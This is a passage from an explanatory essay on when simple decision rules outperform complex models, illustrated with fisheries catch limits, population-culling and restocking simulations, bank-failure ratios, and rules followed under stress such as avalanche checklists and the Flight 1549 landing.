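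Suppose the bay has 60 years of records. If the authority sets one catch limit and uses it every year, that limit is based on all 60 years. If it sets a separate limit for each of 12 bands of water temperature, each limit is based on about five years, and the typical error in each estimate is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times as large. Separate limits are worth having only if the bands differ enough to outweigh this extra error.

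Al-Najjar and Pai also find that people may choose a coarser rule as the stakes rise. In the bay, for example, an authority that can tolerate a wrong limit in one or two bands might set a separate limit for each of the 12. If one wrong limit could destroy the stock, the authority needs to be surer of each limit, and with only 60 years of records, it would have to merge bands to be that sure. But high stakes can also justify paying for more surveys, which would make a finer rule safer.

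The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to leave free observations unused. Someone with well-founded probabilities can always give a weak observation very little weight, so having it should not make her expected result worse. This is compatible with Al-Najjar and Pai, whose decision-makers start without such probabilities. The disagreement is about how often people have them. An authority with records from 40 similar bays may have well-founded probabilities for the forty-first, while one that faces deep uncertainty may not.

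### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The argument from limited data depends on new cases resembling old ones. The error formula applies to samples from one unchanging source, and Brighton tested take-the-best on cities from the same list as its training cities.

Suppose that warmer water moves the mean yearly change in the stock from 1 to −10, just after the authority has collected 25 years of records. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared error is now 100 for the guess of 0 and 122 for the average of the old records. If the mean had moved to +10 instead, the error would still be 100 for the guess but only 82 for the average. Neither method has a general advantage after the change, because which one does better depends on where the mean moves.

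Simple rules may still cope better with change for some other reason, but low variance on old data is not that reason.

### Responses to conditions nobody has met

In the 1980s, Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam tried to explain why animals often respond less finely to their surroundings than theories of optimal behaviour predict. Their explanation was what they called extended uncertainty, in which the world can change in ways that an animal has never experienced and cannot assign probabilities to. They showed that under this kind of uncertainty, the best rule can be a coarse one that does not adjust even to changes the animal could have predicted.

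*Coherence and Flexibility* (Langlois, 1986) illustrates the reasoning with a game in which the environment can be in one of three states. A player has one specialised action for each state, which yields 3 if it matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. She also has a general action that yields 2 in every state. If she identifies the state correctly with probability $r$, a specialised action yields $3r$ on average, so she should use the general action whenever $r$ is below two thirds.

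Now add a fourth state that she has never imagined, which occurs with probability $u$. Suppose every specialised action loses 50 in this state, while the general action still pays 2. Even a player who never misreads the three familiar states expects only

$$3(1-u)-50u=3-53u$$

from the specialised actions. This is less than 2 once $u$ is above 1/53, or about 1.9%. A small chance of something unimagined is therefore enough to make the coarse rule better.

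But if the general action also loses 50 in the fourth state, it earns $2-52u$ on average, and the specialised actions are better for every value of $u$ below 1. Extended uncertainty therefore favours a coarse rule only if there is also some reason to think that the general action will survive a surprise that the specialised ones will not.

Bookstaber's own example is the cockroach, in a passage from *The End of Theory* quoted in Value Investing World's *Coarse rules and survivability* (2017). He imagines a planner who knows every danger a species will ever face but can give it only rules of behaviour, with no information about those dangers. He suggests she copy species that have already lasted a very long time. Cockroaches have survived for some three hundred million years while jungles turned to deserts and predators came and went. They escape by running when a puff of air moves the tiny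 hairs on their legs, and in Bookstaber's account they ignore everything they might see, hear or smell as they do so.

The long survival of cockroaches is weak evidence that this rule protected them, because cockroaches also eat almost anything and breed quickly. Bookstaber looks only at survivors, but one would also have to count the species that had equally simple rules and died out. The escape rule also fails against some new dangers, such as poisoned bait, which makes no puff of air.

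Bookstaber's example of the great tit is more useful because it explains how the behavior could help. The bird often eats plants and insects that are less nutritious than others it could easily reach. Bookstaber argues that this leaves the bird worse off today but helps it survive if its food supply changes unexpectedly. A bird that already eats several foods can still eat the others when one disappears. It may also eat the less nutritious foods for another reason, such as finding out which food is best.

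### When acting on a signal does more harm than good

The economist Ronald Heiner gave a more exact reason for ignoring information in 1983. People who can take an action do not always take it at the right time, so they may do better to rule it out altogether. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it is the right time for the action, $r$ the probability that they act when it is, and $w$ the probability that they act when it isn't. If acting at the right time gains $g$ and acting at the wrong time loses $\ell$, the action is worth keeping when

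$$\pi r g-(1-\pi)w\ell>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{r}{w}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\ell}{g}$$

Suppose the authority has closed the bay and might reopen it early whenever a sonar reading suggests that the stock has recovered. Reopening at the right time earns £1 million, and reopening too soon does £50 million of damage. If the odds that the stock has recovered are even, reopening early is worthwhile on average only if $r/w$ is greater than 50, which means the reading must trigger reopening more than 50 times as often when the stock has recovered as when it has not.

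If sonar detects 90% of real recoveries, acting on it loses money on average when it gives false alarms in more than 1.8% of the years without a recovery. With false alarms in 1% of those years, the policy gains £200,000 a year on average. With 5%, it loses £800,000 a year, and the authority would do better to ignore the sonar and keep the bay closed until the planned date. If the stock has recovered in only one year out of ten, the detection rate must be at least 450 times the false alarm rate, up from 50 times.

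Heiner's condition can justify keeping a bay closed whatever the readings show, but with different stakes it favours acting on almost any signal. Suppose that one puff of air in 100 comes from a predator, and that a cockroach gains 1,000 by escaping and loses 1 by running away needlessly. The required ratio is then about 0.1. A cockroach that runs at every puff has a ratio of 1, which easily meets the condition.

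Heiner also argued that people become less reliable as their environment becomes more volatile, so they should give up more actions and their behaviour should become more predictable. Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, a summary of his paper, adds that they will give up some actions that would help in rare conditions. That could be dangerous when the rare condition is an emergency, unless the action would help enough in an emergency to pass the test.

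Langlois and Thomas Miceli later showed that more volatility doesn't always make behaviour more rigid. Someone who can still understand her situation well enough may gain from adjusting more often as it changes more often. This fits an older principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to cancel out. Langlois and Miceli think the most likely pattern is fixed behaviour in a stable world, flexible behaviour in a moderately volatile one, and fixed behaviour again once people can no longer keep up. The fixed rules at the two extremes would differ. In the game above, a player always takes the same specialised action in a stable world and the general one in a very volatile world.

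To use Heiner's condition, somebody must estimate $r$ and $w$, usually by checking how often the signal was right in the past. The condition is therefore easiest to use when the situation resembles past ones. The authority can make these estimates for recoveries like those on record, but if a new parasite makes dead fish show up on sonar as live ones, the old false-alarm rate no longer applies.

### Whether fine-tuned responses fail worse

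Fine-tuned responses may fail more often in new conditions because they usually depend on more things staying the same. If a plan relies on ten relationships, each with an independent 2% chance of breaking down, the chance that all ten hold is about 82%, compared with 98% for a rule that relies on only one of them. But the plan may survive the loss of one relationship if the other nine can make up for it, while the rule has nothing else to rely on. A fishing model that tracks water temperature might also detect the start of an unusual warming that a stock survey misses.

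How badly a response fails also depends on its margin for error. A plan that sets next year's catch at the most the fish stock can bear has no margin, so even a small surprise can do serious harm. A rule that sets the catch at half that amount can absorb a larger surprise. But a detailed plan can include a margin too.

In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues simulate an economy in which firms face new technologies, incomplete information and structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how the economy works. When the firms replaced very simple, short-sighted expectations with less naive learning rules, neither the firms nor the economy as a whole did any better. This supports the view that sophistication can be wasted in a changing world. But the researchers had to program every surprise in advance, and their results don't show that the sophisticated rules led to disaster.

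### Predicting bank failures

Real banking crises can be used to test a simple rule against one that uses more information. A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts, so it shows how large a loss the bank can absorb. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio, which is central to the international Basel rules, weights each asset by its risk before dividing.

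Suppose a bank has £5 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets, made up of £80 billion in bonds with a risk weight of 0 and £20 billion in loans with a risk weight of 1. Its leverage ratio is 5% and its risk-weighted ratio is 25%. If the bonds lose 7% of their value, the loss exceeds the bank's capital. The leverage ratio treats bonds and loans the same, so a wrong risk weight cannot distort it.

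Haldane and Madouros (2012), both at the Bank of England, argued that regulators trying to catch a crisis should learn from a dog catching a frisbee, which keeps its viewing angle constant just as a fielder does. Two years later, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, another Bank of England paper, reported three findings:

- Simple methods of setting capital requirements sometimes beat complex ones, especially when data were limited or extreme losses were relatively common.
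- Simple indicators often did better than complex ones at predicting which banks would fail in the global financial crisis.
- Short decision trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, predicted failures about as well as regressions that used more information.

Gigerenzer co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent of the psychological research. But others reached similar results. A speech published by the FDIC (2013), which insures American bank deposits, cites work by OECD economists on 94 banks between 2004 and 2011. In that work, the leverage ratio was a highly significant predictor of default, and the risk-weighted ratio was not significant. Among 417 banks that failed between 2008 and 2012, the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones.

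Simple measures do not always do better. In a pre-crisis analysis, Estrella and his co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that both kinds of ratio were strongly informative. The risk-weighted ratio was the best predictor over long periods but was not consistently better over periods of less than two years. *Bank Failure Prediction Models*, which covers 4,316 banks, compared the Texas ratio with fuller models that also used measures such as earnings and liquidity. The Texas ratio is a simple measure of a bank's bad loans against its means of absorbing losses. The fuller models did slightly better, and improved clearly when the Texas ratio replaced their own measures of capital and asset quality.

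Haldane had also reported in 2011 that capital ratios based on the market price of a bank's shares gave clear warnings more than a year before the crisis. Such a ratio is simple to calculate, but a share price reflects what many investors know about the bank, so the ratio's success is poor evidence for ignoring information.

Where the leverage ratio did do better, it is hard to say why. Regulators and banks may have estimated risk weights from too few data (the limited-data argument), or the crisis may have been unlike anything in those data (the argument from novelty). Or banks that knew how the weights worked may have found ways to hold risky assets with low weights.

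This last possibility also affects the leverage ratio, which may predict failure less well once banks have to meet it than when they paid little attention to it. The Clearing House's *TCH Publishes Research Note on Shortcoming of the Leverage Ratio* (2016) objects that many banks with excellent leverage ratios failed in the crisis. It also argues that the requirement gives banks a reason to take more risk, because a safe bond and a risky loan need the same capital and the loan pays more. The Clearing House represents large banks, which gain from lower requirements, but the incentive is real. The United States already had a leverage requirement before 2008, and it did not show how weak the country's banks were.

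In 2026, regulators still use both ratios. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, describes the final version of the Basel III accord as a step back towards simplicity. The accord sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3% alongside the risk-weighted requirements. Small American banks with enough capital may choose to meet a higher leverage requirement instead of the risk-weighted ones. This option has made the two measures harder to compare. It disrupted the reporting of two risk-weighted ratios, so Shakiba had to leave them out of one test of models of bank failure. Regulators relaxed the leverage requirement for the largest American banks from April 2026, partly because it discouraged low-risk business such as trading government bonds.

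When both requirements are in force, a bank that holds many supposedly safe bonds reaches the leverage limit, and one that holds many risky loans reaches the risk-weighted limit. The protection also depends on where regulators set the limits. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?*, tested several models of bank failure on data from American banks from 2000 to 2018 and concluded that the Basel III capital requirements are too low.

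## Which features keep a rule from causing catastrophe

Whether a rule protects people from disaster depends on what it makes them do. Ignoring information is not enough by itself. Six features may help: acting on current observations instead of forecasts, capping how much is at stake at once, keeping well away from a point of no return, holding reserves, moving in reversible steps, and having a safe default when information is missing.

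Practitioners already use versions of most of these features. Gutfraind interviewed experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering about how they design for uncertainty. Both groups used multi-layer defence (several barriers, so that one failure isn't enough to cause a catastrophe), robust design and resilience. He then collected more than 110 strategies, each with uses in at least two fields, from articles, books, interviews and his own work. They include parts that break first to save more important ones, contingency plans, and systems that automatically stop a fault from spreading. An engineer adding a second barrier may need to know roughly how hard a blow could be, but doesn't need to predict when it will come.

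Gutfraind collected strategies that recur in different fields but did not compare how often they fail, so the collection is evidence of what people do but not of how well it works. A strategy might spread because it is cheap or because regulators require it. To test a rule, researchers have to follow it many times and count the disasters, as they have done with simulated animal populations and vials of fruit flies.

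### Acting on the observed state

The fisheries biologist William Ricker published an equation in 1954 that researchers still use for fish and insects. One version is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t\,e^{3(1-x_t)}$$

where $x=1$ is the level at which the population exactly replaces itself. A very small population grows about twentyfold in a year, and a crowded one shrinks. The population is chaotic. The highest level it can reach is 2.46, and in the following year it falls to 0.031, a loss of nearly 99%.

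Suppose an authority counts the population every year and removes everything above 2, which requires no forecast. The population then never enters the breeding season above 2, so it can fall no lower than $2e^{-3}=0.100$, more than three times the old minimum. After the first removal, it repeats a four-year cycle of 2, 0.100, 1.484 and 0.348, each time growing next to 2.461 before the authority cuts it back to 2.

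The rule also ends the chaos. Two populations that both exceed 2 are the same size after the cull, so the difference between them disappears instead of growing. Real culls are less exact, and a real population would not repeat such a regular cycle.

The rule fails if the count is old. Suppose the figure of 2.461 takes a year to reach the authority. By then the population has fallen to about 0.03, and an order to remove 0.461 wipes it out. The rule also fails if the survey consistently misses a fifth of the animals. The survey then records a peak of 2.46 as 1.97, so the authority never culls, and the population can still fall to 0.031.

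Random counting errors may do less damage. Hilker and Liz (2020), in *Threshold harvesting as a conservation or exploitation strategy in population management*, simulated a similar population with environmental variation typical of fish stocks. They compared removing everything above a threshold with removing a fixed share every year. When they raised the typical counting error from about 30% to almost 60%, the threshold rule did only slightly worse, but the fixed share nearly always led to extinction. Their errors varied at random from year to year, so the result does not show that the threshold rule would work if the counts were always wrong in the same direction.

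### A cap on exposure

A cap limits how much people can lose at one time, whatever causes the loss. The apprentice's minimum probability of 0.2 limited the payout on any bet. In Ricker's equation, a ceiling on the population works as a cap because bigger booms lead to deeper crashes. The table shows the effect of different ceilings once the population has settled.

| Ceiling | Lowest level | Removals |
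|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | None |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.46 every fourth year |
| 1.5 | 0.335 | 0.96 every second year |
| 1.2 | 0.659 | 0.63 every second year |
| 1 | 1 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.74 every year |

Lowering the ceiling raises the population's lowest level until the ceiling reaches 1. Below 1, the ceiling is the lowest level, so lowering it further brings the population closer to zero.

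A cap can fail by limiting the wrong quantity. A fixed catch limits how many fish the boats take, but not what share of the stock. In Hilker and Liz's simulations with environmental variation, almost every population under a fixed catch died out. Limiting the catch to a fixed share of the stock avoids this problem, but boats still fish when the stock is already small. In the most variable environment they simulated, nearly all populations under a fixed share died out too.

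A cap on each exposure also doesn't limit how often people are exposed, and small risks of ruin add up.

### Distance from a point of no return

Some populations have a tipping point below which they die out even if everybody leaves them alone, for example because the remaining animals can't find mates. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect. Hilker and Liz represent it by adding a factor for finding a mate:

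$$x_{t+1}=\frac{s x_t}{1+s x_t}\;x_t\,e^{r(1-x_t/K)}$$

Here $r$ sets how fast the population grows, $K$ sets its scale, and a higher $s$ means animals find mates more easily. With $r=4$, $K=1$ and $s=0.6$, the unfished population has a natural level of 0.69 and a tipping point of 0.036.

Hilker and Liz then increased fishing to see when the population would collapse. It collapsed from 0.35, about half its natural level, under a fixed catch, and from 0.22, about a third, under a fixed share. When the boats took only the surplus above a set level, the population collapsed only if that level was as low as the original tipping point.

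This happens because a fixed catch or a fixed share raises the tipping point. The boats keep fishing when the stock is small, so the stock must be larger to recover. Boats that fish only the surplus stop before the stock falls to the tipping point, so they don't raise it. A biologist who measures the tipping point in an unfished bay could greatly overestimate how safe a fixed catch is.

A margin also makes errors less dangerous. With a ceiling of 1.2 instead of 2 in Ricker's equation, an authority whose survey misses a fifth of the animals still culls after every large boom, and the population never falls below 0.21.

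But a safety margin against one danger can increase the risk of another. An authority that fears extinction might let the population grow as large as possible to keep it far from zero. In Ricker's equation, the largest population is followed by the worst crash.

### Reserves

Reserves let a process continue after a loss, as dormant seeds do for a desert plant. Sah, Salve and Dey (2012), in *Stabilizing biological populations and metapopulations through Adaptive Limiter Control*, tested a reserve rule on fruit flies. If the number of flies in a vial fell below a set fraction of the previous generation's number, they added females from backup vials until it reached that fraction. Applying the rule requires two counts but no model of how the flies breed.

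They kept 24 separate vials for 15 generations, or 45 weeks. They gave the larvae little food and the adults plenty, which makes fly populations boom and crash. Eight vials got no restocking under the rule, eight had a floor of 25% of the previous generation's population, and eight had a floor of 40%. The average change from one generation to the next, relative to the average population, was 19% smaller with the lower floor and 40% smaller with the higher one. The restocked vials also died out less often, but the difference was not statistically significant ($P<0.15$).

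In a second experiment, they kept 48 pairs of vials for 17 generations, moving some flies between the two vials in each pair but restocking only one. The total number of flies in a pair fluctuated 16% less with the lower floor and 20% less with the higher one. Whole pairs also went extinct less often, but this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance ($P<0.054$).

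The experiments are therefore good evidence that restocking makes population sizes steadier, but weaker evidence that it prevents extinction. The researchers also restarted every vial or pair that died out, so no extinction was permanent. Restocking may be practical, since in their simulations it never required adding more than 30% of the average population per generation.

A reserve can fail when the same event destroys both it and what it was meant to protect. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If one flood would knock out both, they can fail together as often as once in 100 times. Similarly, in the paired vials, a full vial can refill an empty one only if the two don't crash together. According to Sah and colleagues, moving 10% of the flies each generation tends to keep the vials out of step, while moving 30% tends to bring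 them into step.

Reserves may also be too small or in the wrong place. *Local Perturbations Do Not Affect Stability of Laboratory Fruitfly Metapopulations* describes an earlier experiment with eight groups of nine linked vials. In four of the groups, the researchers intervened in only some of the vials, which didn't make those groups more stable. Sah and colleagues attribute the failure to extinctions in individual vials. In simulations, however, Sah and Dey (2014) found that their own rule could work even when they applied it to only a tenth of the local populations and extinctions were common (*Stabilizing Spatially-Structured Populations through Adaptive Limiter Control*).

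### Reversible steps

A mistake is less serious if people can undo it before it does lasting harm. Gutfraind's collection includes designs that are easy to change and prototypes that people learn from before they commit. A fishing authority can similarly open part of the bay for one season and close it again if the count falls. Releasing a moth to eat cactus can't be undone this way because no one can recall the moths.

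Small steps can still lead to an irreversible loss. Suppose an authority manages Hilker and Liz's population with a tipping point, and raises the fixed catch slightly every few years. After each increase, the stock settles at a slightly lower level, and the authority could still reverse the increase. But once the catch passes 0.468, the stock falls from 0.35 towards zero. If the authority is slow to notice, the stock may become too small to recover even if fishing stops. Hilker and Liz point out that the authority gets no early warning, because the stock still looks fairly healthy just before it collapses.

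An action can also be easier to reverse than its effects. The authority can order the boats back to harbour in a day, but the fish stock may take years to recover.

### A safe default when information is missing

If the survey ship breaks down, the authority still has to decide whether the boats may fish. A rule can settle this in advance by requiring the boats to stay in harbour until there is a new count. Many lorries' brakes work similarly. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if it fails, springs apply them and the lorry stops. An aeroplane can't have the same default, because stopping in mid-air would be fatal.

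Leaving a population alone isn't always safe. With $r=5$, $K=60$ and $s=0.025$ in the equation with a tipping point, an unharvested population dies out from almost any starting level, because it booms and then crashes below the tipping point. Removing the surplus above a threshold prevents this for any threshold between about 0.3 and 130. If the authority stopped fishing whenever a survey was missing, it could allow a boom that destroys the stock.

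Culling without a count can be just as dangerous. In the four-year cycle with a ceiling of 2, removing the usual 0.461 in the wrong year would wipe out a population of 0.100 or 0.348. When culling and waiting can both be fatal, the authority needs a second way to count the animals.

### Finding warning signs in past counts

A ceiling of 2 is easy to choose when the equation is known. Hilker and Westerhoff (2007), in *Preventing Extinction and Outbreaks in Chaotic Populations*, propose a procedure that uses only past counts:

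1. Choose a level below which the population has crashed, such as 0.05.
2. Find every crash in the record and note the population one year earlier. The range of these values is the alert zone.
3. Whenever the population enters the alert zone, remove enough animals to take it out again.

They tested this on Ricker's equation with the same growth rate as above. Without intervention, the population was below 0.05 in 8.7% of years. The alert zone ran from 2.27 to 2.46. When they removed 0.25 each time the population entered the zone, there were no crashes in 10,000 simulated years. The removal lowers even the highest peak to 2.21, from which the population falls only to 0.058.

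Alert zones estimated from shorter records also reduced crashes, on average by 40% with 25 years of counts, 69% with 50 years, and 82% with 100 years. Looking back more than one year can make smaller removals sufficient, but it splits the alert zone into several narrow ranges, which makes the rule harder to use.

Removing too little can be worse than doing nothing. The alert zone is about 0.19 wide, so a smaller removal may leave the population inside it. With removals of about 0.14, the population settled into a short cycle of repeated crashes.

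The same procedure can prevent outbreaks. Hilker and Westerhoff used it on a model of the flour beetle, an agricultural pest, and defined an outbreak as any count above 100 adults. Without intervention, 12% of the counts were outbreaks. They added a few adults just before an outbreak was due, which works because adults eat eggs and pupae. With 100 past counts, this halved the number of outbreaks on average, and with 1,000 it reduced the number to about a third.

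All these results come from simulations, and the procedure requires a record of crashes that the population survived. A user could set the crash level higher and learn from milder falls, but this assumes that mild and fatal crashes have the same warning signs. Hilker and Westerhoff say the procedure will probably be difficult to use in most natural systems, where many species and conditions interact and much longer records would be needed.

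### Ceilings and floors compared

Tung, Mishra and Dey (2013), in *A Comparison of Six Methods for Stabilizing Population Dynamics*, simulated ceilings, restocking and combinations of the two. They used Ricker's equation with two growth rates and two habitat sizes, and ran each case 50 times for 50 generations. The simulations included random variation and gave populations of fewer than four animals a 50% chance of extinction. For a fair comparison, they set every method to a strength that halved the population's fluctuations.

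No population with a ceiling died out in any of the four settings. At the high growth rate, many populations died out under methods that only added animals, but a ceiling required moving more animals than restocking did. Restocking to a fixed floor had the best overall score, which gave equal weight to extinctions, effort and a measure of how well the population keeps its genetic diversity.

Someone who considers extinction a catastrophe should not weight these three equally. If extinctions matter much more than effort, the ceiling does better in these simulations.

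The results also show that reducing a population's fluctuations doesn't always make it less likely to go extinct. In one setting, adding a fixed number of animals every generation halved the fluctuations but made extinctions more common. Dey and Joshi (2013) found in *Effects of constant immigration on the dynamics and persistence* that adding a small number of flies every generation made unstable populations of real fruit flies less likely to die out, although their numbers fluctuated as much as before.

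Tung, Mishra and Dey (2016), in *Stabilizing the dynamics of laboratory populations of Drosophila melanogaster*, tested ceilings and floors on real fruit flies. Hilker and Liz report that the ceilings made the populations steadier and reduced their risk of extinction. An experiment with ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, had similar results. These experiments support the simulations, but the fly experiment tested only two ceilings, and its vials lacked the predators, migration and changing weather of real bays.

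### When culling or restocking backfires

Culling can make a population larger. In Ricker's equation, the long-run average is 1 if nobody intervenes. If a pest controller cuts the population to 0.5 every year, the survivors have little competition and grow to 2.24 by the next cull, more than twice the old average. Biologists call this kind of increase the hydra effect, after the monster that grew two heads for every one cut off.

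In *Stabilizing fluctuating populations*, Hilker (2013) calls it the "paradox of limiter control" when culling raises the average population above its equilibrium, the level at which it would stay constant. He and Westerhoff had published on the paradox in 2006. How much it matters depends on when the pests eat the crop. If they eat it before the cull, the farmer may lose more than if she had left them alone, but if they eat it afterwards she gains, because only 0.5 remain. Hilker and Liz suggest that a similar effect explains why ceilings hardly changed the average number of flies in the 2016 experiment, since the researchers counted the flies just before each cull.

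Restocking can make crashes more frequent. Suppose an authority restocks the population in Ricker's equation to one third, the level that produces the largest boom, whenever it falls below that level. The population rises to 2.46 the next year, crashes to 0.031 the year after, and is restocked to one third again. It crashes every second year, compared with 8.7% of years without restocking. If the last animals die before the new ones arrive, the rule has made extinction more likely. A floor of 0.8 works much better because the population then never falls below 0.37.

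The adaptive rule that Sah and colleagues used has similar problems. Franco and Hilker (2013), in *Adaptive limiter control of unimodal population maps*, found that the rule can be useless or harmful when restocking is too weak and extremely costly when it is very strong. The rule's floor can be set as a fraction of the previous population, counted either before or after restocking. Franco and Hilker (2014), in *Stabilizing populations with adaptive limiters*, compared the two and found that using the count from before restocking can increase both the fluctuations and the risk of extinction.

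Whether to cull or restock also depends on whether the danger is extinction or an outbreak. Segura, Hilker and Franco (2017), in *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios*, simulated three situations with a risk of extinction and two with a risk of outbreaks. Restocking could prevent extinctions but make outbreaks worse, while culling prevented outbreaks but could make extinctions more likely. Each method had an effect only when it was strong enough.

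This seems to contradict the finding that no population with a ceiling died out. Tung and colleagues attribute a similar conflict with older research to differences in what causes the crashes. In their simulations, crowding causes crashes, so removing animals from a crowded population protects the rest. If growth doesn't depend on crowding, removing animals only brings the population closer to zero. Tung and colleagues also left out Allee effects, which Segura and colleagues included.

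### What a user must know before setting a threshold

Plotting each year's count against the next year's can help show whether a population ceiling would be useful. If the highest counts come just before the lowest ones, crowding may be causing the crashes, and a ceiling could help. If high counts are usually followed by more high counts, a ceiling may only remove animals that would have protected the population in a bad year.

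The user also needs some idea of the level below which the population cannot recover. Past counts seldom show this level, because a population that fell below it would have died out. Similar populations elsewhere may provide an estimate, but it will be rough, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

The margin should depend on how old and inaccurate the counts are. In Ricker's equation, a ceiling of 2 gives no protection once the survey misses more than 19% of the animals, while a ceiling of 1.2 still leads to some culling until the survey misses more than half.

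Finally, the user must know how large an intervention has to be and whether people can carry it out in time. In Hilker and Westerhoff's simulations, removing 0.25 ended the crashes, but removing 0.14 could make them worse. The authority must also complete the cull before the next breeding season, which it can't do if the crews refuse to cooperate.

A user can learn all this without being able to predict the population in any particular year. But the user still has to know how this population behaves, and a new disease or predator can make that knowledge out of date. If a disease starts to kill most of the young fish, the old ceiling may still prevent booms, but the user can't tell from it how many adults the stock now needs to survive.

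## Why ease of following matters under pressure

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if the crews ignore it, so a rule that is easy to follow can do better than a slightly more accurate method. *Less can be more* (Haksöz, Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, 2018) reviews a test on 51 real data sets. An advanced form of regression was right 79% of the time, and a rule that used a single clue was right 78% of the time. Suppose someone in a hurry always applies the rule correctly but sometimes misapplies the regression, and that she is right only half the time when she misapplies it. The regression is then the better choice only if she misapplies it in fewer than one case in 29.

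How easy an instruction is to follow doesn't depend on how it was worked out. The authority could run an elaborate model all winter and then fly a red flag over the harbour, and the crews would find the flag as easy to follow as any threshold rule. Most arguments from ease of following therefore support simple instructions more strongly than simple methods for producing them.

### Too little time to calculate

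On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese just after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The pilots had about three and a half minutes before the plane came down, and they had to decide whether it could glide to a runway. The co-pilot, Jeffrey Skiles, said in an interview that this was more a visual judgement than a calculation. A point a gliding plane can't reach rises in the windshield, and one it will pass over sinks. Gigerenzer treats this as a version of the gaze rule that fielders use to catch a ball. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

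American accident investigators later had pilots attempt the return in a simulator. Pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway in about half of their attempts. In one further attempt, the pilot first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened, and crashed. Delay was clearly dangerous, which supports using a quick rule. But we can't tell from one flight how often the rule works, and it could help the pilots only to judge whether a runway was within reach, not to land on a river.

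People can often do the calculation before an emergency and store the answer, but the argument from time assumes they must do it during the emergency. Organisations can also buy time and expertise. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that it makes sense to choose a satisfactory apple in a few seconds, but it is not obvious that an apple orchard should be chosen that way. A fishing authority usually has weeks to calculate, unlike a skipper in a sudden squall.

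### Mistakes under stress

The crew of Flight 1549 started the checklist for losing both engines, but it was meant for a failure at high altitude, and they got through only about a third of it. Even with enough time, people have more chances to make a mistake in a long procedure. The NivoTest, a pocket aid for skiers in avalanche country, has 25 questions, while the Obvious Clues Method has seven. If a cold and frightened skier has a 5% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, she has a 28% chance of completing the NivoTest without a mistake and a 70% chance with the Obvious Clues Method.

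One mistake doesn't necessarily ruin a long procedure. The NivoTest gives each danger sign one to five points and advises against a slope only if the total is above 22, so one wrong answer rarely changes the advice. A much shorter aid by the Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter uses only the official danger rating and the steepness of the slope. At danger level 3, it rules out slopes of 35 degrees or more, so a skier who mistakes a 36-degree slope for a 34-degree one gets the wrong advice.

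Haksöz and colleagues report that soldiers at NATO checkpoints in Afghanistan had only moments to judge whether an approaching vehicle was hostile. Only seven of the 1,060 incidents recorded from 2004 to 2009 were suicide attacks. The reports of those seven gave no useful detail about the vehicle except the number of people in it, so a decision tree fitted to the data would have treated every lone driver as an attacker. Researchers working with the German armed forces instead built a tree from interviews, published research and observation of training. Soldiers using it would check how many people were in the vehicle, whether it slowed down, and what intelligence was available. Haksöz and colleagues say that civilian casualties would have fallen from 204 to 78 if soldiers had used the tree, and that the soldiers would have detected attacks at least as often.

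This striking result comes from applying the tree to old records. It assumes that frightened soldiers would have followed the tree exactly, but the argument from stress requires evidence that they would. With only seven attacks on record, nobody can be confident how many the tree would miss.

### Breaches that other people can see

Closing a bay to fishing is easier to enforce than a catch limit, because anyone on the quay can see a boat leaving, while an inspector has to weigh fish to check a limit of 412 tonnes this year divided among six species. If an illegal trip earns £5,000 and the fine is £20,000, the trip is profitable on average when the chance of a fine is below 25%. The authority can raise the chance above that level much more easily when every neighbour can spot the offence.

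Someone must still be willing to report the boat and someone else to impose the fine, and in a small town both may be related to the skipper. Crews may also switch to harm that nobody can see, such as landing more fish than they report when the bay is open. The red flag works as well here as a simple stock-level rule, because the neighbours only need to see the instruction. A simple calculation helps further only if people distrust the authority and want to check its decision.

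### Resisting one's own reasoning

In the essay "Ethical Injunctions", Eliezer Yudkowsky defends rules that forbid certain acts even when a person has concluded that those acts are right. People are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do, so a persuasive argument for a harmful act is more likely to be a mistake than a real exception.

Suppose that fishing during a closure is the better choice in one closure out of 100, and that a skipper with debts convinces himself it is better in that case and in ten of the other 99. When he is convinced, he is right only one time in 11, so he should keep to the ban unless he gains more than ten times as much from being right as he loses from being wrong. But if he were wrongly convinced only once in 200 closures, he would be right about two times in three. The argument therefore requires his judgement in the moment to be much worse than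 the judgement behind the rule, which it may not be if the people who wrote the rule had debts too.

Avalanche accidents give some support to the idea that people fail to use what they know in the moment. In *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, McCammon (2004) writes that the danger was often obvious in hindsight, yet people with avalanche training had behaved as if it weren't there. In *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, McCammon examined 344 accidents and found that trained victims had taken fewer risks overall, but entirely because they took better precautions against the consequences of an avalanche. Both studies looked only at people who had accidents, so they leave out trained skiers who saw the danger and went home. They also don't show that the victims would have followed a rule.

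A rule resists self-serving reasoning best when its user can't adjust it. The Avaluator, a Canadian avalanche card, gives up some of this protection. It recommends limits but lets users decide how much danger to accept, because its designers expected fixed limits to put off skiers and snowmobile riders who like risk (Haegeli, McCammon and colleagues, 2006, *The Avaluator*). More people may carry such a card, but somebody who badly wants to ski a slope can also pick the limit that allows it.

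### Being predictable to others

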